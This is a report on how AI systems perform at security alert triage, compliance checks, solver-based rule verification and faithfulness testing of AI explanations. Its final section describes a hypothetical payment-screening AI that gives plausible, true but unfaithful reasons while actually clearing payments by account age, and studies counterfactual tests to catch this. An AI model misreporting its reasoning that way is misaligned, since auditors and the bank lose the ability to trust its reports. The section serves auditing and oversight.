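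Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding a single record. Of these alerts, 937 were harmless and 211 belonged to the attack, so 18.4% of the dismissals were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the agents would have done about as well by closing the same number of alerts at random.

Attacks that leave few traces may be hard both to search for and to recognise, which could also explain the link between empty searches and misses. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct made similar decisions once they had evidence. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps to explain its higher miss rate. Searching again did not solve the problem either. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty, but 11.9% after two empty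 results.

The transcripts also show that agents did not investigate more carefully before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The number of searches before the two verdicts differed by no more than 25%, and in four of the five approaches the agent had found less before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. One would expect dismissals to require more evidence, because an analyst has the chance to correct a mistake only if the alert is escalated, but none of the five designs included an instruction to meet a higher standard before dismissing an alert.

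The approaches also missed different attacks. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise most of these attacks with the tools it had, but whether it did depended on how the investigation went. A company that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, with 143 false alarms.

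### How far the miss rates apply

The 40% miss rate comes from one simulated campaign, and almost all of the attack alerts came from its opening stage. The intruder's search for hidden directories on a web server produced 126 alerts, a scan for weaknesses in the WordPress website software produced 94, and a scan for network services produced three. Only two came from the far more dangerous stage where the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine. ALERT-BENCH therefore measures how agents handle web reconnaissance and offers almost no evidence about later stages of an attack.

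Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 also came from two detection rules, which fire when a web server rejects requests as faulty. Neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have an F1 of 0.99, higher than that of any system in the study, including AIDA.

Such a program would be useless on a busy public website, where broken links cause the same errors all day. But because it scores high on this sample, a high F1 here doesn't show that a system investigates well. The low scores are more informative, because the agents did not know about the shortcut and had to judge each alert from what they found.

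The 225 alerts also do not represent 225 independent attacks. The usual 95% interval around Direct-Prompt's miss rate, about 34% to 47%, treats every alert as a separate trial. Another intruder with other tools could produce a rate well outside it. An operations centre that received 134 alerts about one scan would almost certainly notice the scan, so the miss rate per alert exaggerates the danger from a noisy intruder. But if a quiet intruder triggers only one alert, wrongly dismissing it could be enough for the attack to go undetected.

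Most of these alerts also record only attempts. A team might reasonably close such an alert unless the scan had found something, but ALERT-BENCH counts closing it as a miss.

The wording of the agent's instructions matters for the same reason. On a subset of 300 alerts, a single GPT-4.1 agent that used AIDA's instructions and record-keeping caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. The instructions told the agent that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, and that for a scan, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. The researchers had adjusted these instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have improved the result. Still, much of the 40% miss rate may be due to how the researchers set up the five agents rather than to GPT-4.1's limits.

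The reference answers can also be wrong, because Tsegai and colleagues matched alerts to a list of known attack events and counted every unmatched alert as benign. If the list omits an event, an agent's correct decision to escalate it counts as a false alarm. The researchers also found three attack alerts whose log lines differed from lines labelled benign only in the time and a process number, so nobody could tell them apart by the text of the line alone.

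### Answering questions about an attack

Other benchmarks cover newer models but test different skills. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on eight attacks staged against a fictional company's Microsoft cloud account, with 57 tables of logs to query. The researchers linked each alert to the accounts, addresses and other items involved in it, then generated questions whose answers lie several links from a starting alert. For example, an agent might start with a suspicious login and have to name an account the intruder used later.

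A correct answer to one of the 589 test questions earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains an intermediate finding earns partial credit: 0.4 for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest average at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so 0.606 does not mean that 61% of the answers were right. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.338, so newer models might also do much better than it on ALERT-BENCH.

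*SIABench* is closer to alert triage, but it supplies the agent with the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 135 alerts with a recording of the relevant network traffic. In a set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96. In a second set of 35, GPT-5 was right on 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 31. The second set contained only five attacks and each model missed one, which is compatible with a true miss rate from below 1% to about 70%.

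The same two models struggled to reconstruct whole attacks. Jajodia and colleagues tested them on 25 investigations containing 229 questions in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation, but it got every question right in only eight investigations. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in five. Errors spread because later questions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic can't analyse it.

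SC Media reports that GPT-5 scored 56.2% on ExCyTIn-Bench in its high-reasoning mode. A seller could therefore quote GPT-5's score on security investigations as 98% (on SIABench's larger alert set), 56% (on ExCyTIn-Bench) or 20% (the share of SIABench investigations that the model completed).

CyberSOCEval (2025) is further from triage. It tests the analysis of malicious software and threat reports, and Jajodia and colleagues describe its report questions as multiple choice. Microsoft (2025), which helped to build ExCyTIn-Bench, argues that such questions reward guesswork. A system that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. According to Verdict, Microsoft also objects that CyberSOCEval does not fully test how agents deal with live, noisy data. Microsoft is promoting a rival benchmark, but both objections matter to anyone predicting how a system will handle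 a queue of alerts.

Even a well-designed test question usually reveals that something happened, whereas a triage agent has to determine that itself. For most alerts, the right answer is that nothing bad happened. One of the original SIABench questions asked which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an intruder checks a machine for open services. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote it to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan.

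A triage agent also has to decide when to stop investigating. An agent answering a question can stop once it finds the answer, but no single record proves that an alert is harmless. ExCyTIn-Bench's questions all concern real attacks, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting everyone. In triage, the same agent would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. One advantage of questions is that an agent can seldom get them right by luck, because an exact address or account name is harder to guess than a two-way verdict.

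In SIABench's investigations, GPT-4o answered 11 of 12 questions about reconnaissance correctly. In ALERT-BENCH, the newer OpenAI model GPT-4.1 had to decide for itself whether reconnaissance alerts mattered, and it dismissed a large share of them under every approach. The two benchmarks use different material, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that recognising a scan was not the main difficulty.

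Agents do worst when they have no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested models on threat hunting, the search for intruders whom no rule has detected. It gave them databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events in each of 13 categories of attacker behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level in five categories, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it in none.

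That 3.8% is not a triage miss rate, and it depends on the counting method. TechIntelPro's *Simbian benchmark finds frontier LLMs fail at cyber defense* reports that, in a run with 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the attack evidence per category. One step by an intruder may generate thousands of log records, so a system can find the step and still miss most of its records.

### Figures from working security teams

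Tests on staged attacks don't show how well systems handle the alerts that companies actually receive. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand investigations from working operations centres. Each record includes the analyst's steps, the results of each query and the final verdict. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells security monitoring.

CORTEX divides triage among several agents. One assigns the alert to a type, such as an unusual login or a new user account, and others gather evidence and check it against set conditions. For logins from two places, for example, they check whether the places are more than 500 miles apart and too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. A final agent writes the report, and CORTEX escalates the alert if any of the checks warrants it.

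CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. Wei and colleagues do not name the underlying model in the main text, so it is hard to say how far the result reflects what current systems can do.

The results table also omits recall, the figure a security team would most want. A system with an F1 of 0.78 could catch every real threat but raise many false alarms, or raise no false alarms but miss 36% of the threats, and a buyer can't tell which from the F1 alone.

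Wei and colleagues also report that CORTEX reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. They define this rate as the share of "non-actionable" predictions that disagree with the reference answer, but a wrong "non-actionable" prediction would normally be a miss, not a false positive. If the figure is instead the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX escalates, as the name suggests, the invented company would still have to investigate about 14,200 of its 99,900 harmless alerts each month.

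The analysts' verdicts are the reference answers, so the scores measure agreement with analysts. If an analyst wrongly closed a real attack, CORTEX would get credit for closing it too.

TechIntelPro reports that Simbian, the company behind the Cyber Defense Benchmark, claims 95% accuracy in customers' live environments when a model runs inside the company's software. The claim doesn't include a base rate or a miss rate, so buyers can't tell how many attacks the system misses.

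### Checking files against a written rule

Written criteria might make compliance decisions easier. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2026) tested this on the files that control GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software. A badly written file can expose passwords or give an intruder more access than the job requires.

In one study, four small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B) checked 95 files from Java projects against 30 criteria drawn from GitHub's own documentation, such as whether a file fixes outside components to an exact version. The models answered yes, no or not applicable for each criterion, and each made 2,850 judgements.

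All four models agreed on 27% of the judgements, and three of the four agreed on another 39%. Raw agreement can be misleading, however, because raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Suppose two auditors each pass 90% of controls. If they decided at random, both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 87%, they exceed chance by 5 of a possible 18 percentage points, and their kappa is 0.28.

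The four models' ratings also had a kappa of 0.28, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two raters. The models agreed fairly well on whether a file was divided into clear parts, but poorly on security and worst on permissions. A low kappa shows that some of the models must be wrong, but not which ones. Even a high kappa would not show that they were right, because models can make the same mistake.

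Abrokwah and Ghaleb compared the models' answers with human verdicts on 295 items. Gemma 3 had the highest F1 for "yes" answers, at 0.34. When it answered yes, it was right 32% of the time, and it found 36% of the items for which yes was correct. GPT-5, a much stronger model that the researchers used to settle disputes, had an F1 of only 0.20 for "yes" answers. Its overall accuracy was 48%, almost the same as Phi-4's 49%.

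These scores probably understate how the models would do on an ordinary file, because the 295 items seem to come from cases the models had disputed. GPT-5 did better elsewhere in the study, agreeing with a human reviewer on 87% of 79 disputed cases. Abrokwah and Ghaleb do not explain how this fits with the 48% accuracy on the larger set, and an auditor should not rely on either number without that explanation.

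Their estimate that the files pass between 28% and 38% of checks has a related problem. When the models disagreed about an item and neither GPT-5 nor a reviewer settled it, the researchers recorded it as non-compliant. The estimate therefore counts unresolved disagreements between the models as failures by the projects. An auditor who recorded unclear evidence as a failed control would make the same mistake.

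Many disputes concerned whether a rule applied. Some models reported a violation because a file did not validate its inputs, although the file had no inputs. Others flagged the lack of a fixed version for components stored in the project itself, where GitHub does not allow one. Models also flagged missing error handling when the build tool already stopped on every error. In each case, the model treated something missing from the file as a breach. The ALERT-BENCH agents made the opposite mistake by treating a search that returned nothing as a sign that the alert was harmless.

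## Can a decision be proved to follow the written rule?

The models that checked GitHub files often disagreed about whether a rule applied. One remedy is to use a language model only to read the rule and the evidence, and to have a program that follows strict logic apply the rule. An engineer writes the rule in formal logic, translates the case into facts and uses a solver to check whether the verdict follows. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

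The solver compares the verdict with the rule and the facts, so the check doesn't depend on knowing how the AI system reached the verdict or on trusting its explanation.

### One rule, two readings

Suppose a company has this rule for its live systems: "Production access requires multi-factor authentication and an approved ticket, except in a declared emergency, when approval may follow within 24 hours." A ticket is a logged request for permission. An engineer first names the facts on which the rule depends:

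- *M*: the person used multi-factor authentication.
- *T*: a manager approved the ticket before the person gained access.
- *E*: the company had declared an emergency.
- *L*: a manager approved the ticket within 24 hours after the person gained access.

The text leaves open whether an emergency waives authentication. On a narrow reading, an emergency only gives the manager more time, so access is compliant exactly when

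*M* and (*T* or (*E* and *L*)).

On a broad reading, the exception replaces both requirements, so access is compliant exactly when

(*M* and *T*) or (*E* and *L*).

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, both factors, approval beforehand | Compliant | Compliant |
| Ordinary day, both factors, no approval | Violation | Violation |
| Emergency, both factors, approval seven hours later | Compliant | Compliant |
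| Emergency, password only, approval seven hours later | Violation | Compliant |

The engineer checks the verdict "compliant" in the last case by giving the solver the rule, the facts and the opposite verdict, "not compliant". Under the broad reading, these statements contradict each other, so "compliant" must follow. They are consistent under the narrow reading, and the solver would instead prove "violation".

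If the login record does not show whether the person used a second factor, the narrow reading cannot settle whether the access was compliant. The solver can produce one scenario in which it was and another in which it was not, so an auditor knows which evidence to ask for.

The engineer can also use the solver to find any case where the two formulas give different results. They differ only for emergency logins that had no second factor but that a manager approved within the following 24 hours. The company has to decide which reading it meant, because that cannot be determined by logic.

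### Access policies that are already formal

A rule already written in a formal language doesn't need to be translated. Cloud providers let customers write access policies that a computer enforces directly, an approach called policy as code. A policy might allow a group of users to read certain files if their requests come from the company's network.

Amazon's Zelkova translates such policies into formulas for a solver. A customer can ask whether anyone outside the company could read a set of files. The solver treats the user, the action and the file as unknowns and searches for any combination that the policy would allow. If it proves that none exists, the answer covers every possible request.

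Testing cannot cover every possible request, as a proof can. With 10,000 users, 1,000 actions and 100,000 files, there are a trillion combinations, and a million tests would cover only one in a million of them. Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, was designed with such proofs in mind. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action, and a request is allowed only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

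A proof about a policy may no longer hold after someone adds a rule. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) therefore considers properties that hold however a policy is later extended. There are infinitely many possible extensions, but the paper reduces checking such a property to an ordinary search for a proof.

The company still has to state the right property to prove. A proof that no outsider can read its customer files is of little use if the company forgot that a contractor's account counts as an insider.

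### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Most compliance rules are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal logic. Engineers call this autoformalization when a machine does it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks, a product that uses autoformalization to test a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom work for AWS, describe how the product works and report tests of it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

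In the first stage, a language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing. In an optional review, experts can inspect the result in structured English, try example questions on it and have a solver search for contradictory rules.

The second stage starts when the chatbot answers a question. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises ("the passenger was denied boarding") and a conclusion ("the passenger is due a refund"). A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. By default, the product gives a verdict on a claim only if all three translations support it.

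The solver then compares the claim with the policy. The claim is valid if the conclusion must be true, invalid if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. If the premises contradict the policy, the product reports "impossible". It checks for this first because any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a solver could otherwise "prove" both that the passenger is due a refund and that she isn't.

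In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can enter in the low season, and the chatbot says no because the price is $35.75. But the park also sells discounted credits. Using them reduces her senior discount to 25% but lowers the total to about $35.34, which she can afford. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper combination.

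### What the 99% measures

Bayless and colleagues report soundness of over 99%. In logic, a checker is sound if everything it confirms is valid. Their measure is weaker. It counts wrong confirmations as a share of all decisions, including the many in which the product confirmed nothing, so a checker that never confirmed anything would score 100%.

The researchers tested the product on 522 question-and-answer pairs based on ConditionalQA, a public dataset of questions whose answers depend on stated conditions. Of these pairs, 349 were valid. They made most of the invalid pairs by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no, so the errors may differ from those a real chatbot makes. The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, or three for each pair.

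| Method | Confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Reported soundness | Precision | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 176 | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 354 | 22 | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Three judge models must agree | 330 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |

In its strictest setting, the product failed to confirm 84% of the valid answers, and about one in 14 of its confirmations was wrong. The panel of judge models confirmed almost twice as many answers and made twice as many wrong confirmations, so a confirmation from either was about equally reliable.

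A later version of the paper with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives similar figures: 99.4% soundness, 94.4% precision and 14.9% of valid answers confirmed. The judge panel's precision was 92.4%. Only 10 of the product's 179 confirmations were wrong, so the gap in precision is too small to show which method is more reliable.

Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the product's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of its confirmations would be correct when 95% of the chatbot's answers were valid, but only about 41% would be correct when 10% of the answers were valid.

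AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", rather than soundness, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the setting that exceeded 99% soundness, the product's ordinary accuracy was 42.7% because it rejected so many valid answers. A buyer who reads the 99% as the share of correct answers that the product recognises would be badly misled.

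Bayless and colleagues say they deliberately accepted a low share of confirmations because a false approval can harm a bank or hospital far more than a false rejection. That choice is reasonable if people or software can deal with the rejected answers. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only return findings and never block a response, so each customer has to decide what to do with unconfirmed answers.

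In a small study of Ryanair's refund rules, the product confirmed more statements and made fewer mistakes after experts reviewed the translated policy. Without review, it confirmed 13 of 62 test statements, two of them wrongly. After several person-hours of corrections, it confirmed 20, all correctly. With only 20 confirmations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), and the reviewers had used some of the test statements while making their corrections.

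### Translations that agree and are still wrong

No independent test of Amazon's product appears to be public, but researchers at Stanford have used Texas law to test a related check. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas. If they differ, at least one of the translations changed the meaning.

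The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After a language model located and repaired the faulty step, 79% to 95% matched.

A match does not prove that the translation is right. Suppose the first translation of the production-access rule adopts the broad reading. The English version will then require either authentication and prior approval, or an emergency and later approval. That wording is no longer ambiguous, so the second formula will match the first even if the company meant the narrow reading.

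Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate model to compare the original rules with the English versions. It flagged about 16% of the rules with matching formulas as unrelated to or in conflict with the original, compared with 29% of the others. The comparison model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is not an error rate, but it is a reason to doubt that matching formulas are always faithful to the original rule.

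Exceptions caused trouble in both studies. In Texas law, the English version sometimes turned an exception into a positive requirement, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. Ryanair's policy first refuses refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, and lists special circumstances only later. The software translated these passages separately and produced two rules that contradicted each other for a passenger who was denied boarding.

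Test cases can miss such errors because a wrong formula often gives the right verdict. The narrow and broad readings agree on every ordinary day, so testing a thousand ordinary logins would not show which one the software uses. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues studied 950 machine translations of logic problems and found that 260 gave the correct verdict from a wrong formula. Several of these researchers also work for AWS.

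Researchers measured how well different checks separate right formulas from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a check ranks a randomly chosen right formula above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, and agreement among five repeated translations scored 0.86. A language model they trained for the task scored 0.96, but using it makes the proof depend on another opaque model.

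*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids this by comparing each translation with the output of a conventional grammar program, which always parses a given sentence the same way. It reports near-perfect accuracy, but mostly on artificial puzzles made of short, regular sentences. The method also accepts more than one valid translation of an ambiguous sentence, so someone still has to choose between them.

A proof can also miss errors made in translating a policy into a formal specification. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model translates the policy, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors, but it doesn't show that the specification matches the policy. If the specification misstates a refund policy, for example, the program will enforce the misstated version.

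### Regulations as decision trees

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) translates regulations into executable code, which can express exceptions that span more than one article. For each provision, GPT-5 writes code for when it applies, what counts as complying with it, and how it affects other provisions. A model then scores the code on criteria such as logical completeness, and GPT-5 revises it for up to ten rounds.

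The code for a whole regulation forms a decision tree. For each case, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers a checklist of factual questions about who did what, when and where. Each answer is true, false or absent from the record, and the code uses these answers to determine which articles the organisation violated.

Kim and colleagues compared the results with known verdicts, including 406 decisions by South Korea's data protection commission. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

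| Regulation | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Best competing method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| South Korean data protection law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

On the Korean decisions, Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations. Together with the F1 score, this implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were ones the commission had not found. An auditor could use it to list suspected violations but not to issue findings.

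On a task about US telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor scored 92.0%, slightly higher than the 90.7% scored by GPT-5, a stronger model, on its own. The code's main advantage is therefore that a lawyer can read the conditions and see which one failed.

Kim and colleagues concede that their revision loop confirms only that the code is a well-formed procedure, "not that the encoding preserves the meaning of the statutory text". The F1 score on the Korean decisions was 16 points lower after 14 rounds of revision than after ten.

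### Rules that unfold over time

If a rule requires an emergency login to be approved within 24 hours, nobody can tell at the time of login whether the approval will come. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) check such rules with linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A language model labels the events in a log, and a program called TRAC keeps track of what the rule still requires.

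For an emergency login, the requirement could be that a manager must approve the ticket before the 24-hour deadline passes. If approval arrives first, TRAC reports that the rule is satisfied. If the deadline passes first, it reports a violation and the events that led to it. Before either happens, the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet", so an auditor does not treat a pending approval as a breach.

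Writing a rule this way can also reveal that it is too weak. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. No log can show a violation, because the company might still pay later. The rule needs a deadline to be enforceable.

The researchers compared TRAC with judge models on logs from simulated deliveries, cooking tasks and science experiments. Small models that only labelled events for TRAC did better than the largest models did when judging the whole log. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help them, so they were struggling to reason about the order of events. In a separate test, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled simple patterns across 1,000 steps but got worse on complex ones.

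The reference answers in these comparisons came from TRAC run with perfect labels, so the comparisons measure the effect of labelling errors but cannot reveal a formula that misstates the rule. The proof that TRAC is sound also assumes perfect labels.

### False facts and vague terms

A solver treats the facts it receives as true. If an intruder tricks an engineer into approving a login prompt on her phone, the log will record multi-factor authentication, and the solver will correctly prove that the access followed the rule. An intruder who can declare an emergency in the company's incident software could also use the exception to delay the manager's review by a day.

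Small errors in the facts also add up. Suppose a language model extracts each of the four facts in the production-access rule correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. About 8% of cases would then reach the solver with at least one wrong fact. Some of those errors would not change the verdict, but a proof would not detect the ones that did.

Much of the work seems to be linking general conditions to the details of a case. When Kim and colleagues removed the step that turns each checklist item into specific questions about the case, the share of Korean violations their system found fell by 38 percentage points.

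The code must also specify what to decide when facts are missing. Code-as-Auditor reports a violation only if the record proves one, which suits a regulator that bears the burden of proof. But an auditor who applied the same default would pass a control even if the company had supplied no evidence for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot determine whether the record lacks a fact or the model overlooked it, but it can list every unanswered question for a person to check.

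Some terms are hard to encode because people disagree about when they apply. An engineer can replace the word "reasonable" with an exact number, such as a limit of 72 hours, but that may change the rule. Leaving the word as a yes-or-no question for a person or model to answer preserves the rule, but the proof then doesn't cover the disputed judgement.

In one of the Korean cases, a company had to notify people of a data breach "without delay", and did so soon after its investigation ended. Code-as-Auditor correctly measured the delay from four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. Four months is too long on almost any reading of the rule, but the code could not have settled whether a delay of four days was too long.

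*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that formal reasoning helped less with subjective policies, such as a ban on messages intended to cause harm, because the language model extracted the facts incorrectly. The same problem applies to triage rules that use words such as "suspicious".

Alamdari and colleagues warn of a "Formalism Trap", in which a formal version of a social concept leaves out part of what people mean by it. Someone chooses what to encode and whose interests to put first, and the precision of the formal version can make those choices look more neutral than they were.

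### Reviewing the translation once

Defenders of these methods reply that the gaps exist whichever method an organisation uses, and that formal logic makes them visible. A language model that judges logins directly may apply the narrow reading one day and the broad one the next without anyone noticing. Once the company has chosen a formula, the same reading applies to every later login. Bayless and colleagues argue that this lets one expert review serve many decisions, and that only people with authority over a policy can settle what it means. An outsider can also repeat the proof with a different solver.

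Solver-generated test cases make such a review more effective. The broad formula for production access, for example, contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer logs in with only a password during an emergency, an hour after her manager approved the ticket. *T* is true but *L* is false, so the login violates the formula. If the manager had approved the ticket after the login, the login would have satisfied it. A reviewer who saw those two cases side by side would replace *L* with "*T* or *L*".

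The reply is weaker for long documents. Bayless and colleagues ran their software on a 274-page document and obtained 1,467 rules. At five minutes a rule, one expert would need about 120 hours to read them all, not counting the time to check how the rules interact. Any mistake the expert missed would affect every case that relied on the faulty rule, and an opponent who found the mistake could exploit it repeatedly.

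The facts need ongoing review because every case brings new ones. Even after a company has settled its formula for production access, it has to investigate a random sample of the logins that the solver passed, to find out how often its login records are wrong.

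## Can the system's stated reasons be used as evidence?

A solver can check a verdict without relying on the AI system's explanation, but only if someone has written the rule in formal logic, which nobody has done for most alerts and payments. An auditor who asks why the system closed such a case usually gets an explanation that the system wrote.

### Plausible, correct and faithful reasons

A reason is plausible if someone who knows the work would accept it as a good reason for the decision. It is factually correct if the facts it cites are true of the case. It is faithful if it describes what produced the decision.

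Suppose a catering company pays a new supplier €9,400, and the bank's monitoring software flags the payment because the payee is new. An AI system clears it and writes, "The amount matches an invoice on file, and the payee is a registered food wholesaler." An investigator confirms that both statements are true. The reason is also plausible, since caterers buy from food wholesalers.

But suppose the system has learned to clear nearly every payment from an account more than 10 years old, and the caterer opened its account 12 years ago. The system would have cleared the payment without the invoice, so its stated reason is plausible and correct but not faithful. The investigator can't discover this by checking the invoice. The bank may find out only after a criminal takes over an old account and the system clears the criminal's payments with equally sensible explanations.

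A reason can also be faithful but incorrect. If the system misread €94,000 as €9,400 and cleared the payment because the amount was small, an explanation giving that reason leads the investigator straight to the mistake.

### Changing the facts of a case

Testers check faithfulness by changing one fact and running the system again, which they call a counterfactual test. If the stated reason is faithful, changing a fact it relies on should usually change the verdict, and changing a fact it calls irrelevant should not. For the caterer's payment, the results might be:

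| Version of the payment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Original, with an invoice and a 12-year-old account | Cleared |
| No invoice, 12-year-old account | Cleared |
| Invoice, three-month-old account | Escalated |
| No invoice, three-month-old account | Escalated |

The verdict depends on the account's age, not the invoice. The tester can see this without a reference answer because the test compares the system's verdicts only with each other.

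The tester should run each version several times, because verdicts can vary between runs. If the system clears the original payment in 19 of 20 runs and the version without an invoice in 18 of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Altered cases can be unrealistic. If a tester changes the account's age to three months but leaves 12 years of transactions in the file, the system may escalate the payment because of the contradiction. Deleting the old transactions removes the contradiction but changes much more than the account's age.

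A second problem arises when several causes would each be enough to produce the verdict. Suppose another payment matches an invoice and goes to a payee on the bank's approved list, and the system would clear it for either reason. If the tester removes only one of these facts, the system still clears the payment, so that fact appears not to matter. The system escalates the payment only when both are removed. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls a fact "core" if its absence is certain to change the verdict. By that definition, neither the invoice nor the listing is core, although together they explain the verdict.

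Testing combinations would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. A case with ten facts has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets of facts to remove. Testers therefore try only some of them, so an unchanged verdict is weaker evidence than a changed one.

Changing the facts a system gives as its reasons may change its verdict only if the other facts stay the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected loan applicant what changes would have led to approval. By the time she makes them, she is two years older, and a complex model may reject her again.

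### A test on money-laundering alerts

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built counterfactual tests into a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. For each alert, software retrieves numbered items of evidence from the bank's policies, the customer's file, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then chooses to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, and must cite the items that support its claims. A program checks the output, and the model has to try again if it cited an item that doesn't exist or gave a figure that doesn't match the evidence.

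The system then tests the explanation in two ways. The language model proposes a small change that should reverse the verdict, such as removing signs that the customer split a large sum into smaller payments to avoid attention. Separately, the software removes an item the model cited and reruns the model to see whether its verdict and explanation change.

Banks rarely share transaction data, so the researchers used synthetic data. Their main dataset contains 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model of a real bank's records. They also used a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns. They compared the language-model system with fixed rules, two conventional machine-learning models and simpler versions of the system.

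| Method | F1 for escalations | Citations that exist | Alerts with a valid reversing change | Proper response to removed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Decision trees | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Model of the transaction network | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.41 | 62% | 28% | 39% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.59 | 96% | 41% | 57% |
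| Same, with counterfactual checks | 0.62 | 98% | 58% | 76% |

When the language model was given retrieved evidence, 96% of its citations were real, but it responded properly only 57% of the time when evidence was removed. An auditor who only checks that the cited documents exist would therefore miss many explanations that don't match the decision.

The 58% figure for changes that reverse a decision is hard to interpret. Torres and colleagues counted a change as valid if it altered the result of a separate validator, which could be a set of rules or a simpler model. The figure therefore measures how often the system found a change that altered the validator's result, and the same change might not alter the language model's decision.

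The removal test is more direct because it runs the language model again. But one of its criteria is whether the model stops citing the removed item, and the checking program already rejects citations to missing items. Some of the improvement may come from that program rather than from more faithful reasons.

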